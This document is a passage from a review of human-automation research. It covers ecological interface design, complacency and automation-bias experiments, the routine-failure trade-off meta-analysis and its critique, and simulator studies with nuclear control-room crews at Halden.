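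In skill-based behaviour, people act smoothly and without conscious attention. For example, an operator turning a valve to keep a gauge needle on a mark treats the reading as a continuous signal and corrects each small deviation.

In rule-based behaviour, people recognise a familiar situation and apply a stored rule. They use a meter reading as a sign, which tells them which action to take. For example, an operator adjusts the flow if the valve is open and the needle is off the mark, but recalibrates the meter if the valve is closed and the needle is above zero.

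Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no rule the operator knows fits the situation. Suppose the operator recalibrates the meter and it still shows a flow through the closed valve. The operator then has to think about what the reading means physically, and may conclude that there is a leak. Rasmussen calls a reading used in this way a symbol.

Knowledge-based reasoning is slow, proceeds one step at a time and easily overloads memory, so people avoid it when they can. They may instead keep looking for a rule that doesn't exist. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, one operator told Congress that the crew had been "trying to determine which procedure to go by", although nobody had written a procedure for what was happening.

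van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, apply the same levels to machines. An autopilot holding a heading resembles skill-based behaviour, and software that acts when certain conditions are met resembles rule-based behaviour. Their example of the second is MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. In its original form, it pushed the nose down for 8.5 seconds at a time whenever a sensor indicated that the wing was close to stalling, the autopilot was off and the flaps were retracted. Before two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor indicated a stall from the start of the flight. As van Paassen and colleagues point out, a person watching that signal could have reasoned that an aircraft which was climbing and accelerating normally was not stalling. But the pilots' instruments did not show it.

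### Ecological interfaces

Conventional control rooms often give each sensor its own dial. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, illustrate the problem by imagining someone who has to tie a shoelace by typing commands to two robotic arms. The person cannot see the shoe and has only 15 dials showing the coordinates of the arms, laces and shoe. Tying the knot would be hard, and noticing that a lace had snapped would be even harder.

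An ecological interface, as proposed in *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992), displays every relation between a plant's readings that matters to the plant's goals, along with all the quantities in each relation. When the plant is working properly, these relations follow from physical laws, the equipment and the plant's purpose. A fault breaks at least one relation, and the display needs to show them all because nobody can know in advance which one will break. Designers usually choose what to display by listing possible faults and working out what information each one requires, but this method cannot cover a fault that is missing from the list.

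To find the relations, designers describe the plant at several levels. Rasmussen's scheme has five, which for a storage tank might look like this:

| Level | Description of the tank |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Supplying the next stage of the plant without spills |
| Flows and balances | Mass entering, leaving and building up |
| General functions | Storing, pumping and regulating |
| Equipment | What the pump and valves can do |
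| Physical form | Where the parts are and what they look like |

An operator can move up the table to see why something is there, and down to see how it works. An operator who sees a balance fail can move down to the few pumps, valves and pipes that affect it and ignore the rest of the plant.

Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) give a design rule for each kind of behaviour. To support skill, operators should act directly on the objects in the display, for example by dragging a valve open with a mouse. To support rules, each visual cue should always correspond to the same condition. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked such a cue. They judged how much water was in the cooling system by how full one vessel was, which worked until steam formed elsewhere in the system. To support knowledge-based reasoning, the display should lay out all the levels so that operators do not have to remember them.

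The second rule is the most ambitious because its aim is to turn a reasoning problem into something people can see. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) support it with an experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who had people judge size either by eye or by arithmetic. Arithmetic produced more exactly correct answers, but the spread of answers was over ten times as large because some mistakes were enormous. The experiment tested a simple judgement of size, and Vicente and Rasmussen caution against generalising from it. Researchers have since tried ecological displays with professional operators in simulators.

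### The missing two kilograms

Suppose a tank takes in 10 kg of water a second and discharges 10, so the level is steady. A hole then opens near the bottom and 2 kg a second escapes. An automatic controller keeps the level steady by partly closing the outlet valve, which cuts the discharge to 8. The inflow, the discharge and the level are all within their normal ranges, so no alarm sounds.

If water can leave only through the outlet, the mass M in the tank should change at the rate

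dM/dt = inflow − discharge = 10 − 8 = 2 kg/s.

The steady level implies that dM/dt is zero, so 2 kg/s is missing. If the tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, the level should be rising by a millimetre a second, or 6 centimetres a minute. A mass-balance display could show two arrows next to the tank, one for the expected change in level and one for the actual change. The arrows normally match, but here the expected one points upwards and the actual one is flat.

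The mismatch appears whether or not anyone anticipated the hole. An open drain, or a cracked pipe between the inlet meter and the tank, would cause the same mismatch. Mass is still conserved, but the fault violates the assumption that water can leave only through the outlet.

The display shows that something is wrong but not what. There may be a leak, a flowmeter may be misreading, or the level gauge may be stuck. If the plant can tolerate a brief interruption, the operator can close both valves to narrow down the cause. A hole in the tank will then make the level start to fall. If the reading doesn't change, the cause is more likely to be an instrument or a pipe outside the closed section.

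Small leaks are harder to see. If each flowmeter may be wrong by 1 per cent, their combined error can reach 0.1 + 0.08 = 0.18 kg/s, and a leak smaller than that could be mistaken for measurement error. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) list noisy sensors among the limits of their approach, along with quantities that no sensor can measure and relations that the designers don't understand. The mass balance would also look normal if somebody filled the tank with the wrong liquid. As Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) acknowledge, operators have to trust the designer to have included the right properties, and a property that nobody thought to display can become important because of a fault.

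A computer could run the same calculation and sound an alarm whenever more than, say, 0.5 kg/s went missing. Control engineers have built diagnostic systems that work this way. The alarm would detect the hole even if nobody had foreseen it, and unlike the display, it would work when nobody was looking. The display is more useful afterwards, when the operator has to find the cause and check whether a repair has worked, so a plant might reasonably have both.

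The approach later spread from process plants to other fields. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* reports that many of these projects ran into usability concerns and misconceptions about the method.

### How to test the principles

Each principle implies a comparison that could show it to be wrong:

| Principle | What should happen if it works |
|---|---|
| Involvement in choosing actions | After a long quiet period, operators who choose actions correct a failure sooner than those who only approve them |
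| Visible state and limits | Operators notice a fault that the automation is masking before it runs out of control |
| Predictability | Operators can say what the automation will do next, and quickly notice when it does something else |
| Easy redirection | Operators correct one bad action without switching everything off |
| Adaptive automation | Operators handle failures better than with a fixed division that automates the same amount of work on average |
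| Delegation | Operators make fewer mistakes about which tasks the machine is doing |
| Shared control | Operators make smoother first corrections after a failure than those who had let go of the controls |
| Gradual handback | Operators take over more smoothly than after a sudden handback with equally early warning |
| Reversible actions and extra time | More operators recover from a wrong first diagnosis |
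| Ecological interfaces | Operators gain most on faults that neither they nor the designers have seen before |

The last prediction is hard to test, because an experimenter who creates a fault has already thought of it. The best available test is to have one team design the display and another choose the faults.

### The cliff-edge proposal

All these principles try to make partial automation safer, but Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, would rather avoid it. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, designers should hold automation back until it can take over a whole task with perfect reliability, and then switch to full automation in one step. They argue that either the person or the machine should control a task, because "anything in between only causes problems for system performance". They make an exception for narrow functions that require little conscious thought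 or exceed human ability, such as traction control in a car.

Young and Stanton base their case on the ironies of automation that Bainbridge described. Better displays and training may make these ironies less severe, but Young and Stanton prefer to design them out.

The main objection to waiting is that more people could die in the meantime. Young and Stanton cite modelling that suggests automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They question whether such figures reflect the problems of partial automation, but their main answer is to use the same technology to inform drivers. Adaptive cruise control, for example, measures the distance to the car ahead and adjusts the speed. The same sensors could instead show the driver how fast the gap is closing, which people judge poorly. This would keep drivers in practice but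 lose some of the benefit of automation, since a sleeping driver may not respond to a warning in time.

The claim about everything "in between" is too strong. Airliners have been partly automated for decades, and the accident rates Billings reported do not suggest that this made flying more dangerous overall. Young and Stanton acknowledge that pilots receive far more training than drivers, which may explain part of the difference. Safety also does not require perfect reliability. In the invented figures used earlier, removing the operator made the system safer once failures were more than ten times rarer, even though they still happened.

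Engineers usually find out whether automation is ready by running it under human supervision, which puts test drivers in the role that the cliff-edge principle is meant to abolish.

The proposal is more convincing for tasks with clear boundaries. Van Paassen and colleagues compare a lift, which moves in a closed shaft and stops at a fixed number of floors, with a car in traffic, where almost anything may happen. Designers can describe nearly everything a lift will meet, so it suits full automation. They can sometimes make an open task more like a closed one by limiting where the machine operates. Young and Stanton expected driving without a human fallback to take several decades. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities, but they keep to approved areas and can call on remote staff, so they only partly do without a human fallback.

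### Where the principles conflict

Keeping operators involved gives them more to do, and sometimes they already have too much. Billings cites field studies in which cockpit automation reduced workload during the cruise, when there was little to do anyway, and increased it during climbs and descents, when pilots had to reprogram the flight computer. He wanted automation to help most in the busiest periods and less in the quiet ones. Having more to do in the quiet periods would keep crews alert on long flights. But the busiest periods include the approach to landing, which is one of the phases that demand the most skill, so the automation would take away practice where pilots need it most. Airlines can make up for this by having crews fly some approaches by hand in good weather and light traffic.

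A second conflict is over whether the human or the automation should have final authority. Billings thought pilots should be able to exceed an aircraft's normal limits in an emergency. He cites a crew that banked a wide-body airliner by 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and several cases in which pilots exceeded the legal limits on acceleration and nearly always saved the aircraft, though with damage. A hard limit, which the pilot cannot override, could have prevented such manoeuvres. Billings therefore preferred soft limits, which discourage pilots from exceeding them but can be overridden. Yet he also believed that human error causes more accidents than anything else, and hard limits protect against some of those errors.

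Whether a pilot should be able to override an engine controller depends on the situation. Billings objected to controllers that cut an overspeeding engine to idle even if the other engines had stopped, with no way for the pilot to prevent it. Van Paassen and colleagues consider modern engine controllers so reliable that direct manual control could not make flying safer. Both can be right, because a computer may be better at running an engine within its limits, while a pilot with only one engine left may reasonably decide to risk destroying it.

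The choice between hard and soft limits comes down to a comparison of rates. Let a be how often an aircraft can be saved only by exceeding a limit, and b how often a pilot would exceed the limit by mistake and crash if nothing intervened. A hard limit loses all of the first group and saves all of the second. With a soft limit, pilots save a share s of the first group, and the warning or resistance prevents a share q of the mistakes in the second. The soft limit loses fewer aircraft if

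as > b(1 − q).

Suppose that in 100 million flights a is 2, b is 10 and s is 0.5. If the soft limit stops 95 per cent of the mistakes, it saves one aircraft that a hard limit would have lost, and loses half an aircraft on average. If it stops 80 per cent, it still saves one but loses two. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are hard to obtain. Billings's cases show that a is above zero, but they can't be used to estimate b or q.

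## Laboratory experiments on monitoring and taking over

Real automation failures are too rare for researchers to measure how often operators catch them, but in a laboratory experimenters can schedule failures and count how many people notice. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used such experiments to test Bainbridge's claims that people are bad at monitoring automation and at taking over from it.

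### Missing the automation's failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty volunteers spent four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulation with three tasks. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two at a set level. A computer did the third task, watching four gauges for faults, but it missed some and the volunteers had to catch those.

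Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues earlier described the method and results for 24 people in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992). Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. If the computer detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to see that the needle had shifted and press a key. The computer caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some people and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine.

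The constant-reliability and alternating-reliability groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the next eleven, the alternating-reliability group caught significantly more of the faults that the computer had missed. Its catch rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the gauge automation off. The constant-reliability group improved but still did not reach the other group's rate.

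When the computer's reliability was constant, whether it missed two or seven of the 16 faults in each block made no significant difference. This is odd if complacency comes from long experience of a machine that is nearly always right, because a computer that misses seven is plainly unreliable. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that people form an opinion of a device early on, and are less likely to revise it if the device always behaves the same way.

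"Complacency" may be too strong a word, because people who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. The experimenters had told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges would be automated, although they had also asked them to supervise the automation.

When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the computer's failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether its reliability varied. So people missed failures because other tasks competed for their attention. This does not contradict Bainbridge's point about long, uneventful watches, since the sessions lasted only half an hour and faults came every minute or so. But it suggests that someone monitoring a system alongside other duties can start missing failures within 20 minutes. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that complacency also affects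 experts and that simple practice does not cure it.

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, studied how much less reliable a decision aid must become before people notice. Sixty people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid that was right either 75 or 90 per cent of the time during training. They then checked 100 more of its verdicts and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought it had become less reliable. In some runs its accuracy had dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points, and in others it was unchanged.

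Tan and colleagues found that a good record raised the threshold for reporting a decline. If the aid had started at 75 per cent, a drop of 2.5 points gave an even chance that someone would press the button within 100 verdicts. If it had started at 90 per cent, the drop had to be 4.6 points. Their fitted model also gives the chance that a typical participant would press the button for each size of drop:

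| Actual drop in accuracy | Aid started at 75 per cent | Aid started at 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

People who started with the poorer aid reported small declines more often, but they also reported far more declines that had not happened. For a 10-point drop, the results were almost the same for both groups. A good record seems to have made people less willing to report a decline without making them worse at telling a real one from bad luck. However, those who started with the better aid may have had an easier task, because a 5-point drop from 90 per cent raises the number of errors by half, while the same drop from 75 per cent raises it by only a fifth. The participants also knew to look for a decline, whereas operators of a trusted system usually aren't looking for one.

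### Taking over after a breakdown

In 1995 Endsley and a colleague tested what happens when people have to take back a task from an automated system. Participants made navigation decisions either unaided or with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. Depending on the group, the system recommended a choice, acted with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant objected, or decided alone. The system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

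People who had been using the system took longer to decide after the failure, and the delays were associated with lower situation awareness. They could still report the facts in front of them but understood less well what the facts meant. The researchers thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from working out the answer to passively receiving it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the loss was greatest in the group whose system acted with consent. This casts some doubt on Billings's advice to keep pilots involved by asking for their approval, and supports his worry that approval becomes perfunctory.

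Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tried to find out which parts of a task people need to keep. They divided control into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and tested ten ways of sharing these between a person and a computer. Five of the ten show the range:

| Level | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
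|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| 3. Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty university students had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen. There were too many to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times for a minute each, and the student took over. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked them what was happening, what it meant and what would happen next.

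*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that, in normal operation, students dealt with the most boxes when the computer helped only with implementation. But when the automation failed, students recovered worse if they had not been implementing the actions themselves. Results were also worse when students and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone.

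Contrary to the 1995 experiment, the students were more aware of the situation when the computer made the selection. This may be because choosing was most of the work in the navigation task, whereas students who did not have to choose between boxes had more time to watch them. If so, automating a decision can either free people to watch the situation or remove their reason to watch it, depending on what else they have to do.

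More automation does not always improve performance, even when the automation works correctly. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) had 12 pilots fly a simulator and watch its gauges and lights while a computer found and identified targets on the ground. Either the computer or the pilot fired the weapon. The pilots responded to the gauges and lights faster when they fired the weapon themselves, although Hancock had predicted that full automation would free them to do better on their other tasks. The pilots knew that after the fully automatic run they would have to report how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed, and keeping count may have taken more attention than firing.

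### Following a wrong diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues, at the Berlin Institute of Technology, studied an aid that can be wrong without breaking down. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Nine kinds of malfunction could occur, such as a leaking valve or a faulty sensor, and the students had trained on all of them. They worked in four groups of 14. One had no aid, and the others had an aid that did one of the following:

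- diagnosed the fault;
- diagnosed it and listed what to do;
- diagnosed it, listed what to do and did it once the student confirmed.

The experiment consisted of five 40-minute blocks. All the students worked manually in the first and last blocks, and three of the groups used their aids in the middle three. Nearly all diagnoses were correct with the aids, compared with about 91 per cent in the manual group. Students with the most automated aid took about 21 seconds to order the correct repair, while those with the other two took about 28 seconds. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, so the faster students probably checked less.

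Near the end of the fourth block, each aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students with aids followed it. In the manual group, 13 of the 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. The share who followed the wrong diagnosis was 43 per cent with the diagnosis-only aid, 50 per cent with the aid that also listed actions and 36 per cent with the aid that carried them out, but the differences were not significant.

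Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it went on at their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A log showing that an operator opened the right screens is therefore poor evidence that the operator checked the readings.

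Even so, the students did better with the aids. The aids were wrong about one fault in 19, and students accepted that diagnosis 43 per cent of the time, so they misdiagnosed about 2 per cent of faults, compared with about 9 per cent for the manual group. If students had kept accepting wrong diagnoses at the same rate, they would have done better without an aid only if it was wrong more than about one time in five. This comparison counts all mistakes equally, and the result could be reversed if the aid's rare errors were the dangerous ones.

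In the last block the students worked without their aids. Those who had used an aid could still diagnose faults, and did so faster than in the first block. The only sign of lost skill was in keeping the oxygen level in range during a fault. Students whose aid had only advised them improved considerably at this between the first block and the last, while those whose aid had carried out the repairs got slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues describe this evidence of skill loss as weak.

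They also discuss a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues that used nearly the same simulation but whose results suggested the opposite. People whose aid acted unless they vetoed it coped better after a complete breakdown than people whose aid only advised them, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the veto gave them a fixed period for checking, which the other group did not have, and this may have mattered more than the degree of automation.

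### The routine-failure trade-off

Individual experiments like these are small, and their results often conflict. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 of them to test the hypothesis that a higher degree of automation improves performance when the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. This routine-failure trade-off is also called the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall further.

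Few of the original papers gave the size of their effects, so the researchers used ranks. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by performance, and gave conditions the same rank if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which compares the conditions two at a time:

τ = (C − D) / √(A × B)

C is the number of pairs that come in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. A is the number of pairs that differ in automation, and B is the number that differ in performance. Tau is +1 if more automation always goes with better performance and −1 if it always goes with worse. These are the averages across experiments:

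| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the automated task while automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on that task after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The first two rows match what the hypothesis predicts, but the benefit in normal running is much better established than the harm after a breakdown. Only five of the nine experiments in the second row found that more automation made things worse. The researchers tested only for an effect in the direction they expected, which gave a p-value of 0.03. Testing for an effect in either direction would have given about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

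In six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects actions, the correlations were +0.68 in normal running and −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that the step from analysis to choosing actions is a critical boundary, because people who choose their own actions stay aware of what is going on. They advised designers to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious.

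The figure of −0.90 rests on very little. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from the same Berlin laboratory, which also took part in the meta-analysis. One scored −1.00. The other was the life-support experiment, which scored −0.82 although the loss it found was weak. Ranking hides how large a difference is. The three aids make three pairs, all of which differ in automation. Performance after the breakdown differed in two of those pairs, both times in favour of less automation, so

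τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.82.

A loss ten times as large would have given the same score.

The life-support experiment does not support the proposed boundary either. After losing the aid, students whose aid had chosen actions for them did about as well as students whose aid had only given a diagnosis. Performance fell at the next stage, where the aid had also carried out the actions. The experiment with the coloured boxes pointed to the same stage. On this evidence, an operator who has to take over may need practice in carrying out actions more than in choosing them.

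The experiments provide fair evidence for the direction of the trade-off, but little about its size or where it becomes steep. Nearly all the participants were novices, and researchers who work with professional control-room operators dispute whether the trade-off applies to experts.

### Testing the remedies

One proposed remedy is to hand the task back to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in their 1992 report with another 24 people, who used the same flight simulation. Three groups of six each went through four cycles of ten minutes of manual control, ten minutes with one task automated, and ten more minutes of manual control. A fourth group had no automation. Automating one task helped people with some of the others, although the benefit shrank as they gained practice. They showed no lasting loss when they took the automated task back.

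That is encouraging, but ten minutes is hardly long enough to lose a skill, and a moderate effect could easily go undetected in groups of six. The test also had no group that went without manual control for a long time, so it can't show whether the regular practice protected people. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* describes a test in which 30 people divided their time between manual and automated control in different proportions. The proportion had little effect on performance or situation awareness and mainly changed how hard the work felt.

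Letting people see the automation fail has better support. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 students the most automated of the three life-support aids. For half of them, its very first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before another wrong one. These are the numbers of students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end:

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
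|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, seeing the aid fail once early on cut the error rate from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Students who had seen a failure also looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed, compared with 92 per cent for the others. Their trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they continued to check just as thoroughly.

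*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The Berlin results support the conclusion about instructions, since the experimenters had warned all the students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check it. A warning evidently works less well than seeing the aid fail. But the students who benefited from seeing a failure had seen the same kind that misled the others, so an operator who has seen an aid misdiagnose a fault may be no better prepared for one that freezes or shows old data. Both errors in the group with an earlier failure came after 20 correct diagnoses, so the protection may wear off, although two cases are too few to tell.

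Designers can also give people simple automation alongside a more powerful form, so that they can use one to check the other. In an air traffic experiment published in 2025, 192 people handled simulated traffic with one or both of two tools. The simpler tool highlighted aircraft that were on course to conflict or come close to it, and left the person to resolve any conflict. The more powerful one resolved conflicts itself. The automation failed once for each person.

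People who had both the powerful tool and the highlighting noticed a failure of the powerful tool 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only that tool, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. But if both tools failed together, the miss rate was 15 percentage points higher than with the powerful tool alone, because people had come to rely on the highlighting to show them where to look.

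These figures suggest when such a pairing is worthwhile. Let p be the share of the powerful tool's failures in which the highlighting fails too. Adding the highlighting reduces misses on average if

0.08(1 − p) > 0.15p, so p < 0.35.

If both tools use the same radar data and the same prediction software, p could easily be higher than that. The pairing is safest when the tools share as little as possible.

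The experiment also produced a result that does not fit the routine-failure trade-off. People who had only the highlighting, the lower degree of automation, missed its failure more often than people who had only the powerful tool missed that tool's failure, by 42 percentage points. When highlighting fails, nothing on the screen draws attention to the conflict, so a person has to find it unaided. The visibility of a failure may matter more than the degree of automation.

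### Students, short sessions and staged failures

Of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, 14 used students, one used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts in realistic simulations. The researchers found no sign that experience changed the trade-off, but three experiments are too few to show much. Students who have only just learned a task have little skill to lose. Manzey and colleagues point out that skill loss and habits of reliance develop over months or years in real work, so their experiments may underestimate how badly people perform when they return to manual control.

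People probably monitor better in these experiments than they would at work, because failures are more frequent. The more reliable computer in the complacency experiment still missed 12 faults an hour, while a plant operator may go years without a serious fault. But a student who misses a fault on a simulated gauge faces no danger or inquiry, so may make less effort than a pilot or plant operator would.

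Experimenters can make failures rarer by staging just one for each person, as in the Berlin and air traffic experiments, but each participant then provides only one observation. In the first Berlin experiment, seven of the 14 students in one group followed the wrong diagnosis, which is compatible with a true rate from about 23 to 77 per cent. The experimenters would have needed about 180 students in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between 36 and 50 per cent. The degree of automation may therefore have an effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

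The experimenters had also planned the failures, and participants knew how to handle most of them. The Berlin students had learned to recognise all nine malfunctions, and could identify the real fault once they saw that the aid was wrong. The students with the coloured boxes only had to carry on by hand. These experiments measure whether people notice that automation has failed and can resume a familiar task, but not whether they can work out a fault that nobody has taught them about, and that ability is the main reason for keeping a person as a fail-safe.

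## Simulator experiments with professional operators

Most of the laboratory volunteers were students, so researchers also study professional operators. These studies usually need a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a control room in which a computer model of the plant drives every display. When an operator closes a valve, the pressures, temperatures and alarms change roughly as they would in the plant. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues note in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report for the NRC, that a nuclear control room may have more than 8,000 displays and controls.

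Crews are scarce because they have to know the plant the simulator copies, and plants can rarely spare licensed staff for several days. Many experiments use only six or eight crews. Realism also makes results harder to compare. Skilled operators can reach a good outcome in many ways, so two crews that start with the same fault may soon be dealing with different situations.

### Ecological displays at Halden

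Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested ecological displays at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. The simulator copied a working 1,200-megawatt boiling water reactor, and the six licensed crews came from an identical plant. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the new displays covered only the turbine side, so the researchers compared only the turbine operators' scores.

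Every crew used three types of display:

- traditional displays, which put the plant's original wall panels on screens;
- advanced displays, which added small trend graphs and other graphics to the same diagrams of pipes and equipment;
- ecological displays, which showed relations such as the balances of mass and energy.

The alarms were the same with all three. Crews trained for about seven hours, then worked through six scenarios over two days. Plant procedures could resolve the faults in three scenarios but not in the other three. In each scenario, the first alarm came after five to ten minutes, during which an attentive operator might notice something wrong. The crew then usually had 30 to 40 minutes to deal with the fault.

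Before the trials, experts listed what good operators would do in each scenario. One expert watched the trials and awarded up to three points for each item on the list. Lau and colleagues then adjusted the scores statistically for how difficult the operators said the work was.

The ecological displays had a marked advantage only before the first alarm, and only when no procedure covered the fault. Otherwise, the type of display made little difference. This combined effect of display, scenario and phase accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in scores (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02). If there were no real combined effect, an F value at least this large would arise in about 1 in 50 experiments.

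So the displays helped operators detect unanticipated events but not resolve them, although the theory had predicted both. Lau and colleagues suggest this is because much of the work after an alarm consists of familiar actions, which operators carried out through the same controls with every display. Another possible reason, illustrated by the leaking tank described earlier, is that several faults can break a mass balance in the same way, so operators can see that something is wrong without knowing which fault caused it. Early detection is still valuable because it leaves more time for diagnosis and repair.

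### What six crews can establish

If a display makes no difference, each crew is equally likely to do better with it or without it. All six crews will then do better with it by luck in one experiment out of 64, and at least five will in about one out of nine. An experiment with six crews can therefore detect a large advantage that nearly every crew shares, but it can easily miss a moderate one. Lau and colleagues' analysis also used the size of the differences, which makes it more sensitive than a simple count, but it has the same limitation.

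Their result is weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.02 would usually be, because the analysis tested seven effects. If none were real, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.02 is about 13 per cent. Lau and colleagues had predicted that the ecological displays would help most in scenarios without a procedure. They found a narrower version of this effect, but the direct test of the prediction, which combined the periods before and after the alarm, was not significant (p = 0.19).

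The adjustment for difficulty is also debatable. Both newer displays seemed to make the work easier, so adjusting for difficulty may have removed or distorted part of their effect. With six crews and three scenarios of each kind, only two crews on average used a given display in a given scenario, so one scenario that happened to suit the ecological displays could have strongly influenced the result.

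The finding is still the most direct evidence that an ecological interface can help professionals with faults their procedures don't cover. Results from an earlier full-scope experiment with petrochemical operators, cited by Lau and colleagues, also agreed with many of the laboratory results. But testing a second group of nuclear crews on new faults would add more than any further analysis of the first six crews.

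### Does the routine-failure trade-off appear in control rooms?

The 2014 meta-analysis supported the routine-failure trade-off mainly with experiments on students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the few experiments with other participants and found no consistent pattern. For example, more automation improved routine performance among airline pilots but made no significant difference to air traffic controllers on any of six measures. However, they used the meta-analysis's ranking method, in which a small experiment tends to score zero even if automation has an effect, because few of its differences are significant.

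They also tested the hypothesis themselves at Halden and reported the results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer assistance. In each scenario, the crew first tested a set of pressure relief valves, one of which stuck open. A disturbance later triggered the relief valves, and an automatic reactor shutdown then triggered them again. Each time, the crew had to close a second valve quickly to avoid losing coolant. The automation could not deal with the stuck valve because it stopped when the conditions for its next step were not met.

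The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. Situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the trade-off to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, several of whom had carried out the meta-analysis, raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusion.

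In this experiment the plant failed while the procedure aid kept working. Wickens and colleagues wanted a test in which the aid stopped working or gave wrong advice, because they thought a working aid might well help a crew to manage a broken valve. This is a fair limit on the result, but the test is still relevant. From the crew's point of view the automation did stop, and it left them with the problem. Handling plant faults that automation cannot is a large part of an operator's job. The experiment did not test an aid that gives a wrong instruction with no sign of uncertainty.

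The study did not measure routine performance. Wickens and colleagues are right that it therefore cannot test the whole trade-off between performance when automation works and performance when it fails. An earlier table by Jamieson and Skraaning, apparently about the same experiment, lists its performance result under routine work. But a study can still test the harm after a failure on its own, and that half of the hypothesis matters more for safety.

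The measure of situation awareness was indirect. After each scenario, operators rated the importance of eight plant readings, and the researchers counted how often their ratings matched those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. This is the most serious of the five objections, because the measure omits knowledge of the plant's current state, which is central to situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that control-room research has no fully validated measure, and that the meta-analysis had itself accepted indirect ones. This reply is a good reason to apply the same doubts to both sides, but it does not show that awareness improved.

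Eight crews may be too few. With eight crews, a simple comparison between two degrees of automation has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is very large, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' individual differences. Jamieson and Skraaning's strongest reply was to add data from two more scenarios, which they calculated raised the chance of detecting an effect to 94 per cent. They again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). But the 94 per cent figure assumes an effect of a particular size, so they could still have missed a smaller loss.

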